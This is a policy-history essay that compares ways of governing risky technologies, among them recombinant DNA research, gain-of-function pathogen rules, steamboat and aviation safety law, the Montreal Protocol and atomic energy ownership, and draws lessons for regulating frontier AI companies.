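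One advantage of having no statute was that NIH could relax the rules without a vote in Congress. The system is hard to assess, however, because the danger it was meant to prevent turned out to be almost non-existent. Grace considers how much the precautions would have helped if the danger had been real. In the example, a dangerous organism escapes about once a month and the rules halve that rate. This would halve the number of outbreaks if the organism caused a mild stomach illness, but would only delay the disaster by about a month if it could destroy civilisation.

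### The dispute over Asilomar

Admirers of Asilomar point out that scientists delayed their own work to protect others before anyone had been hurt. Berg believed that biologists won public trust by being open about the risk, and would have lost it if outsiders had exposed the risk instead. Grace adds that the rules improved laboratory safety in general. The new methods had attracted many scientists with no training in handling microbes, whose habits shocked experienced microbiologists.

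The critics object mainly that the organisers deliberately kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda, although one working group still called for a treaty against military uses. Sheldon Krimsky, a historian of the controversy, complained that participants assessed the experiments scientists wanted to do and ignored commercial and other uses. Many participants also wanted to avoid government regulation. Issues in Science and Technology calls the biologists' self-policing a small part of a longer process in which Cambridge and other cities argued over the rules and rewrote them.

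The decision to exclude weapons looks worse in hindsight, because the Soviet Union was then building a secret biological weapons programme that later engineered antibiotic-resistant bacteria. But academic biologists could hardly have stopped that programme, and if they had spent the four days on weapons, they might not have reached an agreement about laboratories. Scientists later tried a similar process for stem-cell research. According to Grace, it failed because the dispute was not about scientific questions.

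Agreement may therefore have required a narrow agenda, but that doesn't mean scientists should have decided alone how much risk their neighbours would bear. The Cambridge board is the best evidence that they did not need to decide alone, because its members learned enough in a few months to approve the research and to ask for safeguards that the scientists had not proposed.

### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

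In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, both with NIH funding, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have been infected, but it rarely passed from person to person. The researchers wanted to learn which mutations would make a pandemic possible. Critics feared that the altered virus would escape, or that someone would use the published papers to make it. Experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger abilities became known as gain-of-function research.

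In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which ended up lasting about a year. Berg's group had stopped before doing the experiments they feared, whereas the influenza researchers had already finished theirs and were trying to calm a public argument about publishing the results. Fouchier's and Kawaoka's papers both appeared in 2012, after a US advisory board first asked them to leave out key details and then changed its mind.

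NIH had to judge research it had funded. In December 2011 three of its senior officials, including its director, Francis Collins, and the head of its infectious-disease institute, Anthony Fauci, defended the research in a newspaper article titled "A flu risk worth taking". The virologist Wain-Hobson objects in *The Fauci factor* that nobody had weighed the experiments' risks against their benefits before the controversy began. Wain-Hobson has long opposed the research, but the complaint points to a real weakness in funding conditions, because the agency that enforces them may have to admit that its own grant was a mistake.

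The government imposed the next pause. In October 2014, after a series of safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House halted new funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, according to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. SARS and MERS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses. Collins later said that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that NIH had exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Officials could only ask privately funded laboratories to join the pause.

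The pause ended in December 2017. From then on, a US health department committee had to review any proposal that might create an enhanced "potential pandemic pathogen" before NIH could fund it. NIH chose which proposals to send to the committee, and sent only three in the first five years. Supporters could attribute the low number to the small size of the field. Michael Imperiale, a virologist interviewed for Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), estimated that perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide did the most worrying work. Critics suspected that NIH was defining the category too narrowly.

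### The rules of 2025 and 2026

The Biden administration wrote a broader policy in 2024. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave the White House science office 120 days to replace it. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear which rules applied in the meantime. Reason (2025) reported that the office missed its deadline. The replacement came more than ten months late.

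The United States Government (2026) policy issued on 20 July bans federal funding for work that could seriously harm society and is substantially likely to produce any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it evade vaccines and recreating an extinct pathogen. The ban would almost certainly cover the ferret experiments of 2011.

Researchers must declare in writing whether their proposals could lead to such an outcome. If a proposal might, the researcher's institution weighs the risks and benefits, and a new body outside the funding agency checks that the project is permitted. That body can also audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers answered no. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose current grants and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years.

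The policy also covers some privately funded research. An institution that accepts federal life-science funding must report each year on risky work that others fund. A laboratory with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar checks, though refusing may count against it if it later applies for federal funding. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would take a new law. In March 2025, members of Congress had proposed an independent board to approve risky projects, according to GAO, the congressional audit office, but those bills also concerned federal funding.

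Some scientists who had wanted stricter rules were unhappy with the policy. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has campaigned for tighter control since the H5N1 papers, said officials could apply it in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought the policy was meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general.

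The suspension gives their worry some support. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网, in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold and that about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Unlike the 2014 pause, which covered three kinds of virus with obvious pandemic potential, the new definition covers any biological agent, so much more depends on how officials interpret "significant negative societal consequences".

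In late November 2026, the suspension was still the main way the new system affected researchers. NIH said in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that flagged projects would stay paused until it had set its own requirements. The policy gives agencies 120 days for their guidance in one passage and 180 in another. The earlier deadline passed on 17 November, and a week later Harvard Medical School was still advising its researchers to watch for the guidance.

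NIH is also preparing to replace the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to cover all biohazards, including unmodified natural pathogens, while reducing paperwork for low-risk research. Compliance would remain a "term and condition of award" (NIH, 2026), as it has been since 1976. The public could comment until 19 October, and NIH has not yet adopted the draft.

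### What would carry over to AI

Grant conditions worked for recombinant DNA research because most researchers depended on one funder. Companies build almost all frontier AI models with money from investors and customers, so a condition on research grants would mainly bind university scientists, who can't afford to train such models. Genentech's reliance on private money made it an exception in its field in 1976, but nearly every important AI developer is funded that way.

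Governments can also influence companies through what they and their grant holders buy. In November 2026 NIH told its grant holders that from July 2027 they must order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a national policy on screening orders. The rule puts pressure even on private suppliers that receive no grants, because they would otherwise lose customers. A government could similarly require its agencies and grant holders to use only AI models that had passed pre-release testing. The pressure on a developer would depend on the share of its sales at stake, and a company could still train a dangerous model and keep it for internal use.

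The voluntary pause would be harder to copy. In 1974 the signatories could name the experiments they wanted to stop, and waiting delayed scientists by some months and perhaps lost them the credit for a discovery. AI companies that call for a slower pace have competitors, shareholders and expensive data centres. Some of the differences have narrowed since 2015, when Grace noted that AI researchers rarely led efforts to reduce AI's risks and that most of those efforts concerned dangers at least fifteen years away. The heads of the leading companies now give the warnings themselves, about systems they are already building.

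A scale of precautions is easier to apply to AI, and Anthropic loosely modelled its safety levels on those used in biology laboratories. But NIH's scale had two advantages over a company's. An outside body set the levels, and it could lower them after experiments such as the polyoma test provided fairly clear evidence about the main fear. A single test of an AI model is unlikely to settle as much, partly because a later model may behave differently.

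The pathogen rules already address AI to a limited extent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out that the July policy sets up a group of officials to monitor the use of AI in hazardous biology but does not ban it. The policy generally exempts purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents. The funding ban would therefore not cover a company that trained such a model with its own money, both because the work is computational and because it uses no federal funds. The ban would apply only if someone sought federal money to make what the model had designed.

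## Binding safety laws for steamboats, aircraft and ozone-depleting chemicals

A safety law can bind a whole industry, whereas a condition on research grants binds only the people who take the money. The United States took 35 years to get from the first expert advice on steamboat boilers to a law that worked. An aviation law came much faster, partly because manufacturers and operators were asking for one. A treaty covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, 13 years after the first warning and before most of the predicted harm had happened.

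### Why steamboat boilers burst

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes the high-pressure boilers on Mississippi and Ohio river steamboats. Each was an iron cylinder about 32 feet long and 42 inches across, with a firebox at one end. Two wide pipes, called flues, carried hot gas through the water inside.

The boiler flues had to stay under water, or they overheated and weakened. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, writes that the water typically stood only an inch above them, compared with about 14 inches in a locomotive. The engine drove the pumps that fed the boiler, so the pumps stopped whenever the boat did, but crews kept making steam at landings to save time. Most explosions therefore happened at or near docks.

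Crews also ran their boilers at high pressures, often 175 to 200 pounds per square inch. The stress in a boiler's wall is roughly the pressure times the radius, divided by the wall's thickness. In a boiler 42 inches across with quarter-inch iron walls, the stress is 9,240 pounds per square inch when the steam is at 110 pounds, and 16,800 when it is at 200. Good wrought iron could bear roughly 50,000 when cold, but riveted seams, poor metal and overheating removed much of that margin.

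### The government pays for experiments

In 1817 a panel appointed by Philadelphia's city council recommended testing boilers under pressure and fitting a second safety valve that the crew could not tamper with. The state legislature ignored the advice, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Congress considered a bill in 1824, after a boiler exploded in New York Harbor, but did not pass it.

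In February 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* blew up at Memphis and killed perhaps 60 people. The House of Representatives told the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to find out why boilers exploded, but boat owners refused to help his investigators. Ingham then read in a newspaper that the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for craftsmen and scientists, had begun its own inquiry. He offered to pay for experiments, which the institute estimated would cost about $1,500. This was the first time the federal government had funded private research.

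The experimenters, led by Alexander Dallas Bache, built a small glass boiler and a larger iron one to test popular theories of boiler explosions. According to one theory, cold water flashed into steam when it hit overheated metal, and the surge burst the boiler. When the researchers injected water into a hot boiler, the pressure fell, and it fell further when they added more. They also showed that water did not break down into explosive hydrogen inside a boiler. Many boatmen believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could cause an explosion, so the team took boilers to a quarry and raised the pressure slowly until the boilers blew up.

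Another group measured how heat affected the strength of iron and copper. The institute reported its findings in 1836 and 1837 and proposed inspections, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties. Few boatmen heard of this work, since the main report was serialized in the institute's journal and otherwise printed in only 500 copies. As late as 1860, a magazine blamed an explosion in Chicago on pumping water into an overheated boiler.

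### The acts of 1838 and 1852

Congress had its experimental evidence by 1836, but most members were not interested in acting on it. The Senate passed a bill in January 1838, and the House resisted it until the *Moselle*, a boat famous for its speed, exploded near Cincinnati in April. Langlois and colleagues put the death toll at 151, while White's *Blood and Steam* (2019) gives 81. The bill became law in July.

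The U.S. Congress' *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* required steamboat owners to have their boilers inspected every six months. When an owner applied for an inspection, a federal judge appointed an inspector, and the owner paid the inspector $5. The inspector had to judge whether the boiler was "sound and fit for use", but the act set no test or standard for deciding this. Inspectors depended on the owners for their income, and Langlois and colleagues describe many inspections as careless or fraudulent.

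The act also relied on the courts. Crew members whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour, and a court would presume that an explosion was due to negligence unless the owner proved otherwise. However, few victims sued, partly because many owners could not afford damages.

In August 1852 the U.S. Congress replaced most of this system for passenger steamers. Every year, inspectors had to fill each high-pressure boiler with water and pump it to one and a half times its working pressure. Water barely compresses, so a weak boiler would leak or split instead of exploding. The law set a working limit of 110 pounds for a new boiler 42 inches across with quarter-inch walls, and weaker boilers had to run at less. By the formula above, a boiler 48 inches across with the same walls would be limited to about 96 pounds.

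The 1852 act also required:

- a supply of water to the boilers whether or not the boat was moving
- iron plates stamped with the maker's name and the quality of the metal
- licences for engineers and pilots, which inspectors could revoke
- nine supervising inspectors, paid by the government, to oversee the local ones.

Anyone who deliberately overloaded a safety valve risked a $200 penalty and 18 months in prison. Enforcement was still imperfect. Bernhardt found that inspectors on the western rivers were satisfied if they could keep pressures to 170 pounds.

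The estimates by Langlois and colleagues of explosions, deaths and distances travelled on the western rivers produce these totals:

| Period | Explosions | Deaths from explosions | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–1838 | 63 | 735 | 246 |
| 1839–1852 | 151 | 1,557 | 92 |
| 1853–1860 | 47 | 578 | 28 |

Steamboat travel was already getting safer before the acts of 1838 and 1852 could have had much effect, because boatbuilders were improving their boilers and pumps. After allowing for that trend, the researchers found that the 1838 act had no effect and the 1852 act had a large one. If the earlier trend had continued, there would have been more than four times as many explosions per mile in 1853 as there were, but only about 1.7 times as many in 1860. The 1852 act therefore seems to have sped up some safety improvements that better equipment would have brought later.

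The estimate is uncertain because a separate pump that kept working when the boat stopped had come into wide use shortly before 1852. The researchers also found a drop, though a less clear one, when they tested 1854 or 1856 as the turning point. By 1860 explosions were no longer the main danger. Scientific American's *Loss of Life by Steamboats in 1860* counted 138 deaths from explosions nationwide and 308 from collisions, with almost all the collision deaths in one disaster on Lake Michigan.

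### Why effective law took so long

Uncertainty about the causes of explosions explains some of the delay before 1836, but not the delay over the next 16 years. Opponents argued that owners would look after safety in their own interest, and the Senate Committee on Commerce was still recording this claim in 1840. But about a third of western steamboats that year had five or more owners, each of whom had little to gain from supervising the crew closely.

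Many members of Congress also doubted that they could interfere with private property, according to *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a Harvard student paper on the steamboat laws. State legislatures could not easily regulate steamboats themselves, since a boat could pass through ten states on one trip. The Supreme Court had confirmed in 1824 that Congress could regulate navigation between states, so the obstacle was at least partly political.

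White argues that the laws came from a fear of sudden, random death rather than a wider change in Americans' view of regulation. That fits the timing of the 1838 act and the fact that Congress acted while travel was becoming safer. Explosions in the months before August 1852 probably also helped the second act pass. One encyclopedia entry, *Steamboat Act of 1852*, puts the toll at more than 700 in eight months, but that is about three times what Langlois and colleagues' figures imply for the western rivers in the whole year.

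Experience and partial support from steamboat owners, rather than fear, explain why the second law was so much better than the first. By 1852 Congress had seen 14 years of useless inspections, and western owners had come to want some parts of a stricter system. They wanted the government to pay for inspections and to license engineers. They also persuaded Congress to drop the presumption that an explosion was the owner's fault.

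### Why the aviation industry asked for rules

After the First World War, Americans could buy a surplus military aeroplane for a few hundred dollars and fly passengers without a licence or an inspection. Travelling stunt pilots did so all over the country, and their crashes were front-page news. Manufacturers struggled to sell new aircraft because surplus ones were so cheap. Operators who maintained their aircraft properly could not easily prove it to passengers, insurers or investors. They also worried that each state would write its own rules.

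Federal certificates would help with most of these problems, so the industry's trade association lobbied for a law. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, said that aviation was the only industry that favoured its own regulation. The industry also had a working example in the Post Office, which examined its airmail pilots, inspected their aircraft and had a much better safety record than the travelling pilots.

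Congress still took several years to pass a law. Members disagreed about whether federal law could cover flights within a single state, and about whether one department should run both military and civil aviation. In September 1925 a navy airship, the *Shenandoah*, broke up in a storm and killed 14 people. The army officer Billy Mitchell accused his superiors of negligence, and President Coolidge appointed a board to settle the argument. The board advised keeping civil aviation separate from military aviation, and Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in May 1926.

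The act gave the Commerce Department several duties:

- examining pilots and mechanics and issuing licences
- registering aircraft and certifying those fit to fly
- setting traffic rules, such as safe altitudes
- investigating accidents and publishing their causes
- building and lighting air routes.

To get a design certified, a manufacturer submitted drawings and calculations of the loads it could bear, and government inspectors examined and flew the aircraft. Further copies of a certified design needed much less checking. Certification also let officials act quickly after a crash. In 1931 an airliner lost a wing and crashed in Kansas, killing the football coach Knute Rockne. The department temporarily barred similar Fokker aircraft from carrying passengers because inspectors could not see whether the glue inside their wooden wings was sound.

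Nobody kept reliable national accident records before the act, so the years before and after it can't be properly compared. Airline crashes rose to 51 in 1929 as flying expanded rapidly. Passenger deaths then fell from nearly 30 per 100 million passenger-miles in 1930 to about three in 1940. Licences and inspections probably contributed, but so did all-metal airliners, radio navigation and better weather forecasts.

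The department's dual role also caused trouble, because it was supposed to promote aviation while investigating crashes in which its own radio beacons might be at fault. After a crash in 1935 killed Senator Bronson Cutting, the department mainly blamed the airline, while a Senate committee blamed the department's navigation aids. In 1938 Congress gave accident investigation to a separate board. Rules that an industry wants can still be good, but here officials needed some distance from the industry to enforce them credibly.

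### The warning about CFCs

Companies used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and solvents because the chemicals were stable, did not burn and were barely toxic. Molina and Rowland's paper, published in *Nature* in June 1974, argued that this stability was the problem. Since nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom (Cl) then destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

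Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again after the reaction, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. CFCs last for decades or longer, so the damage would continue long after production stopped.

The manufacturers replied that this was an unproven theory. DuPont, the largest of them, advertised its case in newspapers and asked for time to do more research, but also told Congress in 1974 that it would stop production if credible evidence showed a threat to health. Scientists' changing estimates of the eventual ozone loss gave the industry some support. The US National Academy of Sciences put the loss at about 7% in 1976, more than 16% in 1979 and only 2 to 4% in 1984.

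American regulators banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, while these estimates were still changing. Spray cans had accounted for about half of American CFC use. Many consumers had already stopped buying them, and some companies had switched to other propellants, which were often cheaper. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration and electronics, where their use kept growing. DuPont ended most of its research on substitutes around 1981, when further regulation looked unlikely.

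In May 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by a third or more since the 1960s. None of the models had predicted this ozone hole, and its cause was still in dispute when governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Research flights over Antarctica that month collected strong evidence that chlorine was responsible, but the scientists on the project announced their first results two weeks after the signing.

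### How the Montreal Protocol worked

Each industrial country had to cap its annual consumption of CFCs at its 1986 level from July 1989. The cap fell to 80% of that level in July 1993 and 50% in July 1998. Developing countries that used few CFCs could delay complying for ten years.

The Montreal Protocol weighted each chemical by how much ozone it destroyed. A tonne of CFC-113, a solvent, counted as 0.8 tonnes of CFC-11, which manufacturers used in foam. A country could therefore make the same progress towards its limit by cutting ten tonnes of CFC-113 or eight tonnes of CFC-11, whichever was easier.

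Consumption meant production plus imports, minus exports, so governments could calculate it from the records of a few factories and customs offices instead of monitoring millions of refrigerators.

The Montreal Protocol's trade provisions gave countries an economic reason to join. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from non-members, and they later stopped importing non-members' products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. From 1993 members could no longer subtract exports to non-members when calculating their own CFC consumption, which the treaty limited. A member that made 100 tonnes and sold 20 to a non-member was counted as consuming 100 tonnes instead of 80.

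A country that refused to join would gradually lose its suppliers and customers. The threat was probably not enough by itself, because China and India joined only after richer countries agreed in 1990 to help developing countries pay for the change. Members also agreed that year to end CFC production by 2000, and later brought the deadline forward to 1996 for industrial countries.

### Why DuPont changed its position

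In 1986 DuPont accepted international limits on CFCs, and about 18 months later, in March 1988, it announced that it would phase them out.

Diplomacy is the best explanation for the change in 1986. Environmental lawyers had sued the US Environmental Protection Agency to force further regulation, and members of Congress were threatening to act. American companies already faced the aerosol ban and feared more rules that their European competitors would escape, whereas a treaty would bind everyone. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, stresses this concern in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991).

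The timing of the 1988 announcement suggests that new scientific evidence prompted it. On 4 March DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March a panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had already declined over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere, by more than the models had predicted, and that CFCs were probably to blame. One of DuPont's own scientists had worked on the panel. The company announced its decision nine days later, in line with its 1974 promise.

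*There's Money in the Air* (1997), by James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, gives a commercial explanation for DuPont's support for restricting CFCs. CFCs had become cheap and earned low profits, with many companies making them, and they brought in only about 2% of DuPont's sales. Substitutes would cost several times as much, so customers would buy them only if governments restricted CFCs. DuPont was large and had strong research laboratories, so it could expect to do well in the market for substitutes.

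The profit motive helps explain why DuPont could afford to keep its promise, but not why it reversed its position within three weeks, since the market for substitutes had not changed between 4 and 24 March. DuPont also had no substitute ready for many uses, and it would hardly have cut its research in 1981 if it had been planning to profit from a ban. The treaty already required industrial countries to halve their consumption, which made giving up the rest a smaller step.

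### What made binding law possible

| | Steamboats | Aircraft | CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm before the law | Frequent explosions | Frequent crashes | Ozone loss, but no identifiable victims |
| What officials could measure | Boiler pressure | Pilots' skill and aircraft strength | Tonnes produced and traded |
| Available remedy | Better pumps, iron and gauges | Training and better design | Cheap for spray cans, uncertain for other uses |
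| What the industry hoped to gain | Publicly funded inspections | Customers, insurance and uniform rules | Equal limits on competitors and a market for substitutes |

The two steamboat acts are the best evidence that a measurable standard matters, since they covered the same industry only 14 years apart. The 1838 act required only an inspector's opinion and had no detectable effect, while the 1852 act set a numerical limit and a test. The 1852 act also began paying inspectors from public funds, so the improvement can't be attributed to the standard alone. There is still no comparable test for whether a frontier model is safe, which makes it harder to write statutes on AI.

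Available substitutes made regulation easier, but governments did not always wait for them. They regulated spray cans first because replacing the propellant was cheap. In 1987 negotiators limited refrigerants and solvents without knowing exactly what would replace them, and the limits gave companies a reason to find substitutes.

Laws also pass faster when an industry hopes to gain from them, and that hope can shape what the laws contain. Steamboat owners got lawmakers to remove a rule that exposed them to lawsuits. The aircraft industry's rules put pressure on the travelling pilots who competed with it. Even so, neither law was bad for passengers.

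Of these cases, steamboats best fit the common claim that safety law follows disasters, not warnings. But Congress acted only after 22 years of deadly explosions, and the law that the *Moselle* disaster prompted was the weak one. The loss of the *Shenandoah*, a military airship, had little to do with civil pilots' licences, but it helped end an argument in Congress over a law that the industry already wanted.

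The aerosol ban of 1978 is a clear counterexample, because regulators acted before anyone had measured any loss of ozone. The Montreal Protocol is a more mixed case. The ozone hole alarmed the public and probably made agreement easier, although negotiators did not officially rely on it. But the hole was not a disaster like the *Moselle* explosion, because no individual death could be traced to it and most of the predicted deaths lay decades ahead. In 2020 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty and its later amendments would prevent about 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

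## Government ownership, from atomic energy to proposals for AI companies

The US government controlled atomic energy through ownership, rather than by regulating private owners as safety laws do for boilers and factories. It built the industry during the Second World War, and in 1946 Congress made it the only lawful owner of the most dangerous materials and the plants that produced them. In 2026 several politicians proposed that the government also own part of the leading AI companies, but mostly to share their profits rather than to make them safer.

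### A letter and a small committee

In the summer of 1939 Leo Szilard and Eugene Wigner, Hungarian physicists who had moved to the United States, drafted a letter to President Roosevelt. Albert Einstein signed it because the president would recognise his name. They warned that a chain reaction in uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs of a new type" possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it controlled. They wanted a link between the government and the physicists, a secure supply of uranium ore and money for experiments, and did not ask anyone to stop work.

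The letter was dated 2 August, but Roosevelt did not learn of it until 11 October, when the economist Alexander Sachs brought it to the White House. The president set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards. The committee obtained $6,000 for experiments with uranium and graphite, and work went slowly for nearly two years.

A British report did more to persuade officials than the letter, which people often credit with starting the bomb project. In July 1941 a committee of British scientists estimated that a bomb would need only about 25 pounds of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily. The estimate gave officials a basis for planning, and Roosevelt approved a much larger effort that October. By June 1942, when the army took charge of what became the Manhattan Project, the United States was also at war. The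 project cost about $2 billion.

Szilard persuaded some journals to record when they received papers on fission but delay printing them. According to Issues in Science and Technology, Soviet physicists noticed the missing papers, concluded that a bomb was a real possibility and pressed Moscow harder to take it seriously.

### The Franck Report

Germany surrendered in May 1945, which removed the physicists' original reason for building the bomb. In a report completed on 11 June, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck and including Szilard, opposed dropping the bomb on Japan without warning.

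The Franck Report, signed by seven scientists, argued that the United States would lose its monopoly on the atomic bomb within a few years. Scientists elsewhere knew the basic physics, so other countries could build bombs even if Washington kept its research secret and tried to control the supply of uranium ore. Crowded American cities would then be open to surprise attack, and only an international agreement could protect them. Other countries would be unlikely to trust the United States to keep such an agreement if it had just used the bomb without warning. The report therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb to observers from many countries, in a desert or on a barren island.

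Franck took the report to Washington but could not see the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, so he left it with an aide. A committee chaired by Stimson had already advised using the bomb on Japan without warning. On 16 June the committee's four scientific advisers, who included Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, reported that they could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war. Officials could therefore reject the report on the advice of other scientists who had worked on the bomb.

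The Chicago scientists also disagreed among themselves. In a July poll of 150 of them, 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan, followed by a chance to surrender, and 26% wanted a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present. About 70 people signed Szilard's petition against using the bomb unless Japan had first refused published terms of surrender. The army kept the petition, and President Truman probably never saw it.

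The timing also weakened the scientists' position. In 1939 the government couldn't start work on a bomb without physicists, but by June 1945 they had almost finished it, and officials no longer needed their consent. The report's forecast was good, since the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. But a demonstration might not have prevented an arms race, because Soviet spies had already reported on the American project and Stalin had started his own.

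### What Congress took in 1946

After the war, the War Department backed a bill to create a powerful commission with part-time members and an administrator who could be a serving military officer. Anyone who broke the commission's secrecy rules would face up to ten years in prison. Scientists from Chicago and other laboratories travelled to Washington to lobby against the bill, and most of them supported Senator Brien McMahon's rival bill, which would have five full-time civilians run the commission. The difference between the bills was smaller than the campaign suggested, because the War Department's bill also formally put civilians in charge.

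In February 1946 Canadian police arrested members of a Soviet spy ring, and Congress added much stricter secrecy to McMahon's bill. A section called "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information". Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August, and the new Atomic Energy Commission took over the following January. The act covered four kinds of property and knowledge:

- Fissile material: the commission owned all of it, and private holders had to hand theirs over for fair payment. Uranium mines stayed in private hands, but nobody could transfer the ore without a licence.
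- Production plants: only the commission could own a plant able to make significant amounts of fissile material. Companies such as General Electric ran these plants under contract.
- Patents: nobody could patent an invention that was useful only for making fissile material or atomic weapons. Congress cancelled existing patents of this kind and promised their owners compensation.
- Information: data on atomic weapons, on producing fissile material and on using it to generate power became "Restricted Data" unless the commission released it. The rule covered even ideas that a scientist had developed without any access to government files.

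Since the government had built nearly all the plants, the act took little from existing companies and mainly kept new ones out.

The scientists gained civilian control, but lost much of the openness they wanted. The act allowed the death penalty for anyone who passed on Restricted Data in order to harm the United States, a harsher punishment than any in the bill they had defeated. It also cut Britain off from the research, despite wartime promises to share it, and Britain went on to build its own bomb. Scientists still sat on the commission's main advisory committee, but the government could ignore their advice, as it did when they opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949. It later revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance.

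State ownership did not guarantee safety either. In December 1949, operators at the government's plutonium plant in Hanford, Washington, deliberately released thousands of curies of radioactive iodine into the air in a secret experiment. People living downwind learned of it only in 1986. A private owner might have behaved just as badly, but government ownership made it easier to classify the evidence.

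### The Baruch Plan

The Franck group's main goal, international control, failed in 1946. In March, a report written largely by Oppenheimer proposed a world authority that would own or manage uranium mines and every plant that could make bomb material. Inspection alone seemed too weak, because a plant could produce fuel for either reactors or bombs. If the authority alone could lawfully run such plants, any national plant would be evidence of cheating.

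Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had chosen as his negotiator, presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June. He added that no country should be able to veto punishments for breaking the rules, and that the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet agreement. Stalin was already building a bomb and would probably have rejected any plan that let foreigners run Soviet plants, though critics have blamed the plan's failure on Baruch's position on the veto.

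### Private companies return

By the early 1950s the government wanted a civilian nuclear industry, but its own monopoly prevented one. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own reactors under licence and patent civilian inventions, though the government kept ownership of the reactor fuel until 1964. The Atomic Energy Commission now had to both promote and regulate the industry, as the Commerce Department had done with aviation. Congress split those jobs between two bodies in 1974.

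Companies still hesitated to build reactors because an accident could bankrupt them and insurers offered only limited cover. In 1957 a government study estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. The Price–Anderson Act, passed that year, limited total liability for an accident to $560 million, or 8% of the worst-case property damage. Private insurance would pay $60 million of this and the government the rest. Congress had responded to the companies' worries about accidents by protecting them financially, which made reactors easier to build but no safer.

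### Proposals for stakes in AI companies

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and President Trump both favoured public stakes in AI companies. Sanders's *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* argued that the companies had built their models from the public's books, songs and computer code, mostly without permission or payment. On 5 June Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said of the American people (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). Later that month he argued that a stake would make Americans rich (Hale, *'It would make 'em rich'*, 2026).

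Sanders introduced his bill on 18 June. The largest AI companies would pay a one-time 50% tax in stock to a public fund. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI work. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president from a list supplied by Congress and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that a 5% dividend would pay everyone in the country more than $1,000. That is roughly right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion and the country has about 340 million people.

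Altman reportedly suggested a much smaller share, with the leading American developers each giving a 5% stake to a government fund (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*, citing the Financial Times). At OpenAI's valuation in March, its contribution would have been worth $42.6 billion. Altman presented the idea as a way to share the gains from AI, and OpenAI was also trying to ease political pressure in Washington. Anthropic denied discussing a stake with the administration, though Sanders points out that the company had once suggested national funds that would own shares in AI.

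In an interview on 28 September, Trump ruled out nationalising the leading AI developers but said he "might" take shares in them, as Stan reported in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He relied on law enforcement to keep them safe, saying "I have a guardrail" and naming the Department of Justice, according to News' *Trump cites Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks* (2026). He told TIME (2026) that regulation could put the companies out of business.

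In late November Trump said it was "probably not too late" to take a stake in Nvidia, which makes many of the chips AI companies use (Mint, *‘Maybe I should do it’*, 2026). By early December the government had not announced a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic.

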